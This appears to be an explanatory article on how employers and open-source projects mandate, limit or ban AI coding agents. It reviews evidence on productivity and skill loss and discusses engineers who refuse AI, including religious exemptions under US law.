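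By then agents were helping with 93% of Meta's code changes, according to 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准* ("Meta announces changes to its AI performance standards"). When nearly everyone uses a tool, a manager learns almost nothing by asking whether someone uses it. Meta also had a practical reason to want less AI use. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* cites a report that Google had limited the number of tokens Meta could have. Yet Meta has been encouraging, but not requiring, staff to try Hatch, an in-house agent that uses more tokens than ordinary coding tools.

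### Why some employers restrict AI

Cost has made even enthusiastic employers more cautious. Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, now limits how much its engineers can spend on them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, said in July 2026 that it was advising staff to think twice about their AI use, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) reports that many employees had got used to choosing the most powerful models, even for tasks a cheaper one could handle. A spending limit discourages this while letting developers decide which tasks are worth the money.

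Older restrictions were mostly about confidentiality, because a developer who pastes code into a public chatbot sends it to another company's servers. Samsung banned generative AI on company devices in May 2023 after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT. Apple restricted ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot the same month because it feared leaks. An agent can expose more than a chatbot, because it chooses which files to read and may open one that contains passwords or customer records.

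Banks have similar worries, along with legal duties to keep records and protect customers' data. JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, and other large banks did the same. From 2024 JPMorgan gave staff its own tool, LLM Suite, which lets them use outside companies' models under the bank's control. The US Space Force paused the use of web-based generative AI in September 2023 because of concerns about data security. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers approved AI models to staff across the armed forces. Apple's approach has changed too, and by January 2026 the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman was describing extensive internal use of Claude on Apple's own servers.

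Each of these organisations found a way to use AI without sending its data to a public service, which suggests that it had objected more to how the tools handled data than to AI itself. Some restrictions remain for particular places and products. JPMorgan blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude in June 2026, after Goldman Sachs took a similar step in April (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*). Anthropic has not offered Claude in Hong Kong, so the banks were probably following its terms.

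In games, the best-known restrictions concern art. Tim Bender, chief executive of the publisher Hooded Horse, told the games site Kotaku in January 2026 that the company's contracts ban AI-generated assets. The same month Valve, which runs the games shop Steam, revised its AI disclosure form for developers to clarify that it covers content players see or hear, not tools that speed up development. A games studio can therefore refuse AI art and still let programmers use coding agents.

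Whether a complete ban makes sense depends on the employer's alternatives. Suppose a bank has 100 developers who each cost $200,000 a year, and AI would make them 10% more productive. A ban costs the bank about $2 million a year in lost productivity. If it prevents a leak that would cost $30 million and has a 10% chance of happening each year, it saves an average of $3 million a year, so it is worthwhile. But if the bank could remove most of the risk by running a model on its own servers for $500,000, it would do better to lift the ban. A small firm may not be able to afford that, and a contractor working on classified systems may have to wait for official approval.

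### Open-source projects that refuse AI-generated code

Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and anyone can send them code. They have less to fear from leaks, since their code is already public, but copyright and reviewers' time matter more to them. Four well-known projects have adopted strict rules:

| Project | Rule | Adopted | Main reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | Forbids content made with the help of AI language tools | April 2024 | Copyright, quality and ethics |
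| NetBSD, an operating system | Presumes AI-generated code to be "tainted" and requires written approval from the core team | May 2024 | Copyright |
| QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another | Declines contributions believed to contain AI-generated code | June 2025 | Contributors can't certify their right to submit it |
| Zig, a programming language | Forbids language models for code, bug reports and comments | By November 2025 | Reviewers' time and the development of contributors |

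The copyright problem is clearest in QEMU, which requires all contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. People normally know where a function came from if they wrote it by hand, but a model trained on a vast amount of code under many licences may reproduce a recognisable part of another program without the contributor knowing. NetBSD has a further concern because its licence lets companies reuse the code with few conditions. If a contribution contained code under a stricter licence, those companies could face unexpected obligations.

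Reviewers' time is scarce because, with AI, a person can take minutes to generate a change that a volunteer needs an hour to check. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* notes that some open-source projects have seen more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their core developers' time. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, announced that they would stop paying for reports of security flaws after receiving many worthless AI-generated ones.

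Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation argues that reviewing a newcomer's work is also an investment in that person. Suppose a maintainer could write a small feature in two hours but spends five helping a newcomer do it. The maintainer recovers the three extra hours if the newcomer later does 20 hours of useful work without help. If an agent wrote the feature and the newcomer only passed the maintainer's comments on to it, the maintainer could have used the agent directly. The argument is weaker for contributors who have already earned the maintainers' trust, but Zig's rule covers them too.

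None of these projects can reliably detect AI-generated code, so their rules depend largely on contributors' honesty. These rules still give maintainers a reason to close a doubtful submission without a long argument. NetBSD and QEMU allowed for exceptions, and Gentoo's council said it could reconsider its rule if a tool did not raise the same concerns.

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accept AI-assisted code. They ask contributors to name the tool in a tag, and a human must take responsibility for the code and its licence. This warns reviewers about AI use without turning away good work. But it doesn't reduce the number of submissions, which may be a bigger problem for a project with three maintainers than for one with hundreds.

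### Whether AI makes developers faster

The case for requiring or banning AI tools depends partly on whether they make most developers faster. In July 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the most cited evidence for the sceptics. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, mostly Cursor and the Claude models of early 2025.

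The developers didn't notice the slowdown and believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%, as Vella and Blincoe note in their review of the research. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it and felt like 80. Vella and Blincoe warn that the small sample and the variety of tasks make the slowdown hard to generalise. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, so they needed less help than someone new to the code.

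METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and described its problems in February 2026. Some developers didn't sign up because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Of those who did sign up, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. In the data METR collected, AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first study (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% for new recruits (from 15% faster to 9% slower), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

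Leaving out those tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, saving 25% overall. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers see savings on only two of the remaining seven and estimate an overall saving of about 14%.

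METR thought developers were likely benefiting more from AI than in early 2025 but considered its data weak evidence of how much. It had trouble measuring time when developers ran several agents at once, and it had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. The 2025 slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because current agents are far more capable. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because an employer that bases a mandate or a ban only on asking staff whether AI saves time may get a confident but wrong answer.

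Field experiments with many more people had already found gains. In trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those who got an early version of GitHub Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most. These trials used autocomplete rather than agents, and a completed task usually meant an accepted pull request, which can be large or small.

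When developers used AI agents, code review became the bottleneck at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. A mandate that makes developers generate more code could therefore achieve little at a company where reviewers are already busy. Spending the same money on better tests might help more.

### Quality and working hours

Working faster with AI may lead to more problems after release. In a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% thought it had made them more productive. But teams that used more AI also had to reverse or repair released changes more often. The survey can't show that AI caused these failures, because teams under pressure to release quickly might both use more AI and make more mistakes.

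People may also produce more because they work more. Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track engineering work, studied more than 500 developers and found that they merged 27.2% more pull requests after their companies adopted AI. They also submitted 19.6% more code outside their normal hours. The second figure counts submissions, not hours, so it can't be subtracted from the first, but it suggests that part of the gain came from longer days. Multitudes' interviews pointed to pressure from employers. Scientific American also cites researchers at Berkeley's business school who found that people worked longer and faster at a US technology company that didn't require them to use AI, so removing a target wouldn't necessarily remove the pressure.

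The evidence supports giving developers access to good agents more than it supports making everyone use them for everything. The average gain is probably positive by now, but developers already use AI where they expect it to help, so a mandate affects only the tasks for which they would otherwise not have used it. Gong and colleagues' result suggests that a high usage target mainly adds low-value use, although a low one may persuade people to try a tool for the first time.

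A ban on AI tools covers every task, including those where AI helps most, so the lost benefit grows as the tools improve. The advantages of a ban come from avoiding risks that speed trials don't measure. For example, a project that can't accept code with uncertain copyright has the same reason to refuse AI-generated code whether AI saves 4% or 40% of a developer's time.

### What the rules do to recruitment and retention

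No published study seems to have compared how many developers apply or resign when employers require AI, ban it or leave the choice to them. The closest evidence about bans is METR's trouble recruiting for its research. Participants were paid and risked having to work without AI on only some of their tasks, yet up to half withheld some tasks to avoid that risk. An employer that bans AI all year asks developers to give up much more. But withholding a task from a study is easier than leaving a job, and people who volunteer for research on AI may like it more than most.

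Mandates can also make work less pleasant. In Vella and Blincoe's survey, engineers consistently felt more productive with AI, but their experience of the work got worse over six months, especially in mental effort and the ability to concentrate without interruption. Some Meta employees told WIRED they were relieved that they no longer had to use AI constantly. These reports don't show that anyone resigned. IgniteTech lost most of its staff, but few companies go that far.

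Each rule probably also affects who applies. Abnormal AI named coding tools in its adverts partly to attract people who wanted to use them, and a ban would presumably attract people who don't. An employer with a moderate rule can choose from both groups. Some engineers refuse AI on principle, and a manager may need to handle that differently from inexperience.

Developers whose employers forbid AI have some reason to fear that their skills are losing value. Almost half of developer adverts mention AI, and companies such as Canva require candidates to use it in interviews. A developer who has spent two years at a bank without agents will have few examples to discuss. They can practise at home, but this takes time and money. Huxiu describes programmers at small Chinese companies who pay 500 to 1,000 yuan a month (about $70 to $140) for the tokens they use at work, because their employers won't.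 Nobody knows how much a spell without AI harms a career, and someone with good judgement about code may catch up within weeks.

An employer with good reasons for a restriction can reduce this worry by letting staff use agents on projects that contain nothing sensitive, such as internal tools. It can also tell applicants what the rule is and when the employer will review it, so that they know before they join.

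Relying too much on AI can also leave developers less skilled. In a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, engineers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. Those with AI were slightly faster, though the difference could be due to chance, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill developers need when they check an agent's work. People who asked the AI to explain things generally did better than those who had it write the code. A token count doesn't show which way a developer used the AI, so a junior developer can meet a usage target without learning anything.

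## Responding to engineers who refuse AI tools

Some engineers refuse to use AI at all. Many more use it for some tasks and not others, or put off learning a new tool. An employer needs to know which of these applies. Someone who hasn't had time to learn how an agent works may need only a free afternoon and a helpful colleague, but a training course will do little to persuade someone who thinks using the technology is wrong.

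### How many developers refuse

Surveys record whether developers use AI but rarely why they don't, so they can't count refusers directly. In April 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) asked people whether they used AI agents at work. Of those who responded, 21% used no AI, 16% used other AI tools but not agents, 4% didn't use agents yet but planned to, and 59% used agents at least occasionally.

Other studies found fewer non-users. In JetBrains' survey, 90% used agents every week, so at most 10% used no AI. In Butler and colleagues' Microsoft experiment, about 2% of the engineers never used it to write code. Microsoft sells AI tools, and not everyone who answers Stack Overflow's surveys is a professional developer, so the true share is probably between Microsoft's figure and Stack Overflow's. Some non-users work for employers that ban AI, and others just haven't tried it. The estimates in the last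 column are therefore rough.

| Group | Closest survey figures | Best estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse all AI by choice | 2% to 21% use no AI, for any reason | 1–10% |
| Use AI selectively | 16% use AI but not agents; 23% write most of their code by hand | 15–25% |
| Delay | 4% plan to start using agents | About 5% |

### Why developers hold back

Developers who hold back from using AI often do so for particular tasks. *Developer Resistance to Generative AI Adoption* (Mueller and Bruhin, 2025) reports interviews with 15 developers, who welcomed AI for tasks of medium complexity but often rejected it for simple and hard ones. Junior and senior developers followed the same pattern for different reasons.

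The pattern makes sense if developers compare the effort of using AI with that of working without it. If an online shop wants to raise its London delivery fee from £4 to £5, a developer who knows the file can change the number faster than they can describe the task to an AI tool. A page that lists a customer's past deliveries takes an hour to write but a few minutes to check, so AI saves a lot of time. New refund rules for orders that arrive in several parcels may depend on decisions nobody has written down, and checking the AI's code could take as long as writing it by hand. A junior developer might avoid AI for the refund rules because they couldn't tell whether the code was right, and a senior developer might avoid it because explaining the problem would take too long.

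Mueller and Bruhin did only 15 interviews, so they couldn't measure how common each reason is. Agents have also improved a lot since 2025 and can probably now do some tasks that developers then considered too hard for AI. A developer who got used to doing those tasks by hand may not have noticed.

For Looi (2026), in *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 147 developers answered a survey in October and November 2025. Looi used their answers about how widely they used AI, how good they thought its code was, and what they expected from it in future to sort them into three groups:

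| | Enthusiasts | Pragmatists | Cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of developers | 56 | 53 | 38 |
| Coding activities that involve AI, out of 11 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Intention to use AI more (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Perceived quality of code with AI (1–5) | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Concern about problems with AI (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Employer has a policy on AI coding | 59% | 26% | 5% |

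The cautious developers used AI for nearly four kinds of coding work on average, so most of them were using it selectively rather than refusing it. They were only slightly more concerned about AI's problems than the enthusiasts were. They also rated its effect on code quality slightly higher than the pragmatists did, yet the pragmatists were much more eager to increase their use of it. So a low opinion of AI's code can't be the main reason for caution in this sample.

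Few of the cautious developers worked for employers with a policy on AI coding. Clear rules may make people more comfortable with the tools, but teams that are keen on AI may also be more likely to ask for rules. Once Looi took other factors into account, having a policy no longer predicted whether developers intended to use AI more, but having tools that fitted easily into their existing work did.

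The respondents came from Looi's own contacts and probably had more interest in AI than most developers. Looi also notes that two groups fitted the data slightly better than three but were too coarse to be useful. The 26% figure for cautious respondents is not a reliable estimate for the whole profession.

### Objections on principle

Many engineers' first objection is that AI writes bad code. An engineer who writes the blog Terrible Software claimed that AI can write code but can't do a developer's job, and received angry replies disputing that it can write code. The blog's later post *The Strange Case of Engineers Who Dismiss AI* quotes several of these replies. One reader wrote "AI can write my bugs for me", and another that AI "can assist a bit under constant supervision". The blogger answers that these opinions are out of date, because current agents can work across a whole codebase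 and repeat a task until it is done, but accepts that AI code still has bugs and needs review.

This objection is the easiest to test, because an engineer can give a current agent a real task and read the result. The blogger also says refusers are falling behind colleagues who use AI, but offers no data.

Other engineers care about how they work as well as what they produce. Miguel Grinberg, who writes Python tutorials, argued in 2025 that reviewing AI's code takes at least as long as writing it, and that learning new things is the part of the job worth keeping. Thomas Ptacek, a developer at the cloud company Fly.io, replied to such arguments in the 2025 essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. Ptacek argued that employers pay developers to solve practical problems, and that people who love the craft can pursue it in their own time.

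Ptacek is right about what employers pay for, but engineers who took the job because they enjoy writing code still lose something when an agent writes it. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 33% of respondents were unhappy at work and 22% were happy, though the survey doesn't show how much of the unhappiness AI caused.

Developers also disagree about copyright. Companies trained their models on open-source code without asking its authors, many of whom had set conditions on its reuse. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites Stalnaker and others' survey of 574 developers, whose opinions on the legal status of AI-generated code varied widely. Many worried about data leaks and had no formal legal guidance. Ptacek answers the copyright objection by saying that programmers have never shown much respect for other people's intellectual property. He is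 accusing the objectors of inconsistency, which doesn't show that the training was fair and has little force against someone who has always followed open-source licences.

Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, objects to AI on environmental and ethical grounds and told Business Insider that "your principles matter". The environmental impact depends heavily on how someone uses AI. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, excluding the energy for training the model. A developer whose agent used the equivalent of 1,000 such prompts a day would consume 0.24 kilowatt-hours, about what a fridge uses in six hours. That is a small amount for one person, but an objector may reasonably care about the whole industry's data centres rather than their own share.

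An engineer who refuses to use an agent for fear that AI will take people's jobs doesn't save a junior colleague's job, because the employer can give the agent to someone else. Ptacek also points out that software developers have spent decades automating other people's work. The fear may still be justified, but engineers who want to protect jobs would probably achieve more by acting together, for example through a union.

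These objections have become harder to act on as more developers use AI. *Ethics of Software Programming with Generative AI* (2024) already argued that programming without it was always a radical choice, because rapid adoption had drowned out individual concerns. Some organisations still take the ethical question seriously. Chelsea Troy, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, said in a November 2026 interview that the organisation was exploring how far coding with agents suits its values and way of working (Lorica, 2026, *The Real Impact of AI on the Developer Job Market*).

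### Whether using AI erodes skill

Some engineers also refuse AI because they fear they will stop learning. The best-known test of this is Anthropic's trial, which *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes in full. The 52 participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

After a warm-up exercise without AI, participants had 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One had to print a message every second while other code ran, and the other had to fetch records and handle missing ones. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

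Anthropic's summary reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a difference of 17 percentage points. The full paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The groups' average times were similar, although four people ran out of time, all of them in the group without AI.

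Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them, which would explain why they did especially well on debugging questions.

The scores of people who had AI varied a great deal with how they used it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
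| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

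The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked questions may already have been more curious or capable. If so, telling everyone else to ask questions would help them less than the table suggests.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. Participants took the quiz immediately after the task, so it doesn't measure what they remembered later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, though they didn't test this. They reason that people using an agent spend less time working out what to ask.

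Other experiments have produced mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI did better on a later test and still had a smaller advantage a week afterwards. Part of the initial gain may not reflect learning, because students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that the gains went mainly to people who had AI explain concepts. Those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

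The same review describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate results but made them worse at working alone afterwards. The harm was mostly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. Weaker puzzle-solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, which would explain some of the gap.

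These experiments all tested people learning something new. None shows whether a developer with 15 years' experience gradually loses the ability to debug by letting an agent do it, as many who refuse the tools fear. The evidence gives junior developers good reason not to let AI write everything while they are learning, but asking it for explanations seems to do much less harm, if any.

### Religious exemptions in the United States

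Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 staff to accommodate employees' religious practices unless doing so would cause undue hardship. According to the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Religious Accommodations Under Title VII* (2026), an employee who sues usually has to show that a sincere religious belief conflicted with a job requirement, that they told the employer about it, and that the employer penalised them for not complying. The employer can still win by proving undue hardship.

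Courts define religion broadly, so an employee doesn't have to belong to a church or hold beliefs that others of the same faith share. In a 2024 case about Covid vaccines, a federal appeals court also allowed employees to combine religious reasons with worries about side effects. But religious language alone isn't enough. Another appeals court rejected claims from hospital workers who said their bodies were temples, because it found their real concern was the vaccine's safety.

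The Supreme Court made undue hardship much harder to prove in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays. Lower courts had let employers refuse any accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount. An employer must now show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". Extra work for colleagues counts only if it affects the business, and their resentment of the employee's religion doesn't count. The employer must also consider other ways to accommodate the employee.

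An employee's objection to technology succeeded even under the older rule. Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) describes a 2015 case in which a federal court in West Virginia awarded more than half a million dollars to a coal worker who believed that a hand scanner for recording attendance would leave the "mark of the beast".

Maus, a Unitarian Universalist who works for a large technology and entertainment company, became the first software engineer known to have a religious exemption from using AI. *Can an Employee Request Exemptions From Using AI?* (The AR Group, 2026) reports that she consulted an employment lawyer and her minister before applying. She asked for the exemption in April 2026 and her employer granted it in May, according to *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* (Gil, 2026). The exemption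 became public in June. Maus now writes and reviews all her code by hand.

No court considered Maus's case. Parts of it were uncertain under the legal test, but her belief would probably have qualified as religious. Someone could hold her environmental and ethical concerns for secular reasons, but Unitarian Universalism teaches respect for the natural world, which connects them to her faith. It wouldn't matter that her denomination has no firm position on AI.

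It is less clear that Maus's belief conflicted with a job requirement, because published accounts don't specify whether the company required engineers to use AI or only encouraged it. If AI was optional, she could have declined to use it without an exemption, which protects her mainly against a later mandate.

The employer's defence would have depended on how much Maus's refusal cost it. She said she finished her coding tasks as quickly as a colleague who used AI, according to Futurism. If so, the company could claim almost no hardship, but this is one engineer's comparison with one colleague. Suppose instead that the company could show she did 20% less work in a job that costs it $200,000 a year. The loss would be $40,000 a year. That is very little for a company with thousands of engineers but might be substantial for a start-up with 15 staff. The law firm Stinson advises employers that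 a measurable loss of productivity matters more than a general complaint about inefficiency.

Engineers may find exemptions harder to get as agents improve. Whittney Barth, who directs a centre for law and religion at Emory University, told Bloomberg Government that an engineer may be harder to accommodate than someone who uses AI only occasionally. An accommodation that is reasonable for an employer today may not be in a year. Nathaniel Glasser of the law firm Epstein Becker Green also points to jobs where AI is part of the whole process. An engineer who won't touch anything an agent has produced could do very little at a company where agents write most of the code.

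David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, obtained an exemption from using AI at work on 25 September 2026, and the case became widely known in October. Durman is a humanist, and Title VII protects non-religious moral beliefs that are comparable to religious beliefs in their importance to a person's life. Mollman (2026) reports in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* that the university had never required Durman to use AI, and that he applied in case it later did. He may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it, and submit documents through sites that use it. The university can review the arrangement if his job or the technology changes.

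### Objections the law doesn't protect

Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *As bosses push workers to use AI* that Title VII doesn't cover personal preferences or political and economic views. An engineer who refuses AI because it writes poor code, spoils the craft, uses other people's work without permission or threatens jobs therefore has no right to an exemption, unless the objection follows from a religious or comparable moral belief. For example, an engineer who objects to data centres' water use might have a claim if their faith requires them to protect the natural world, but a colleague who cites the same figures without such a belief would not.

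Employees without a religious objection have more protection if they act together. Most private-sector workers in the US may jointly raise concerns about their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. This right more clearly protects engineers who write to management together about token targets than an engineer who refuses assigned work. A union can also negotiate over how the employer introduces AI. Stinson reports that some union contracts already require such bargaining, though few American software engineers belong to a union.

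In Germany, employers with an elected works council need its agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A works council could therefore delay a leaderboard of token counts. It has less power over AI use itself. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff using ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did in those accounts.

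British law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and in 2009 an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief about climate change could qualify. An engineer who objects to AI on environmental grounds might therefore have a stronger claim in Britain than in the US. But a British employer can enforce a rule that puts believers at a disadvantage if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. No tribunal appears to have decided a case about refusing to use AI.

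### What an employer can do

An employer can try to persuade an engineer who refuses to use AI, or can train, reassign, exempt or dismiss them. It first needs to find out why they refuse and exactly what they object to, since an engineer who won't prompt an AI agent may still be willing to review its code. The law firm Seyfarth suggests asking whether an employee objects only to using AI themselves or also to colleagues using it, and whether the objection covers AI that runs in the background.

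Employers have the best chance of persuading engineers who tried AI years ago and gave up on it. Developers misjudge how much time AI saves them, so the employer could have the engineer do 20 small tasks, toss a coin to decide which ones to do with AI, and time them all, including the time spent checking the work. This test wouldn't reliably detect a saving of 10%, but both sides would probably notice if AI halved the time. The test also wouldn't address objections about copyright or the environment.

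Training helps engineers who are willing to use AI but don't know how to start, or who fear they will stop learning. A team could let juniors write the first version of anything unfamiliar by hand and then ask AI to explain or criticise it. Anthropic also suggests the learning modes that some AI tools now offer, which aim to build understanding rather than just finish the task.

Some engineers could move to work where AI matters less, such as maintaining a system whose code the company won't send to an outside model. This works only while such jobs exist, and the engineers may see the move as a demotion.

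An employer loses little by exempting an engineer who works well without AI. The employer should then judge the engineer's results and leave AI use out of the performance review, an accommodation that employees may request, according to National Law Review. If the engineer produces less, colleagues may have to do more, so the employer needs to agree on a realistic workload and a date to review it.

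Some companies have dismissed engineers who refuse outright, as Coinbase did with those who missed its deadline. Whether this saves money depends on how much the refusal costs. Suppose replacing an engineer costs $60,000 in recruitment and lost time while the new person learns the codebase. The employer would recover that in three years if AI added $20,000 a year to the value of the engineer's work, and in about seven months if it added $100,000. The financial case for dismissal therefore gets stronger as agents improve, but the employer has to measure the difference in work, because a low token count isn't evidence that an engineer gets less done. It also has to check for a religious objection first, because dismissing someone over a protected belief could lead to a lawsuit.

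### What happens to refusers' careers

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows developers who refuse AI and compares their pay, promotions or job searches with those of other developers, so there are only anecdotes. Maus kept her job and says she hasn't slowed down, but it is too early to know whether she will be promoted as quickly as her colleagues. Terrible Software's claim that refusers are falling behind is one engineer's impression. Osmonbekov cites a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association in which 37% of workers worried about falling behind colleagues if they didn't use AI, but this doesn't show whether anyone did fall behind.

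Engineers who refuse AI tools probably have fewer jobs to choose from, since many adverts mention AI and some interviews require candidates to use it. Title VII also covers job applicants, so someone with a religious objection could ask for an interview without AI, but no case appears to have tested this. Many employers still hold AI-free interviews. In Stephany and colleagues' experiment, software engineers with no AI skills on their CVs were chosen over otherwise similar candidates who listed them in about 40% of comparisons. That result may not apply to engineers who tell an employer they refuse to use AI, since the candidates in the experiment only left AI skills off their CVs.

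A simple comparison of salaries wouldn't show whether refusing AI lowers developers' pay. If refusers are older on average, they may earn more than AI users because of their experience, even if refusing AI has cost each of them a raise. Researchers would need to follow developers with similar jobs and experience, starting before agents became common, and record whether those who didn't use AI had refused it or their employers had banned it.

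A few places still want code written without AI, but there is no sign of a large market for it. Some of them, such as Zig and Gentoo, are projects that depend largely on volunteers. Some banks and defence contractors have restricted AI to protect their data, but they could lift the restriction once they had a secure tool, as JPMorgan did. An engineer who takes a job at one of these companies to avoid AI tools may have to decide again two years later whether to use them.

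Customers might pay more for software written without AI, as some do for handmade furniture. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, people gave writers larger bonuses for posts without an AI label. But those were short promotional posts, and someone buying a payment system mostly cares whether it works. Sellers would also struggle to prove that they hadn't used an AI agent, since buyers can't reliably tell from the code.
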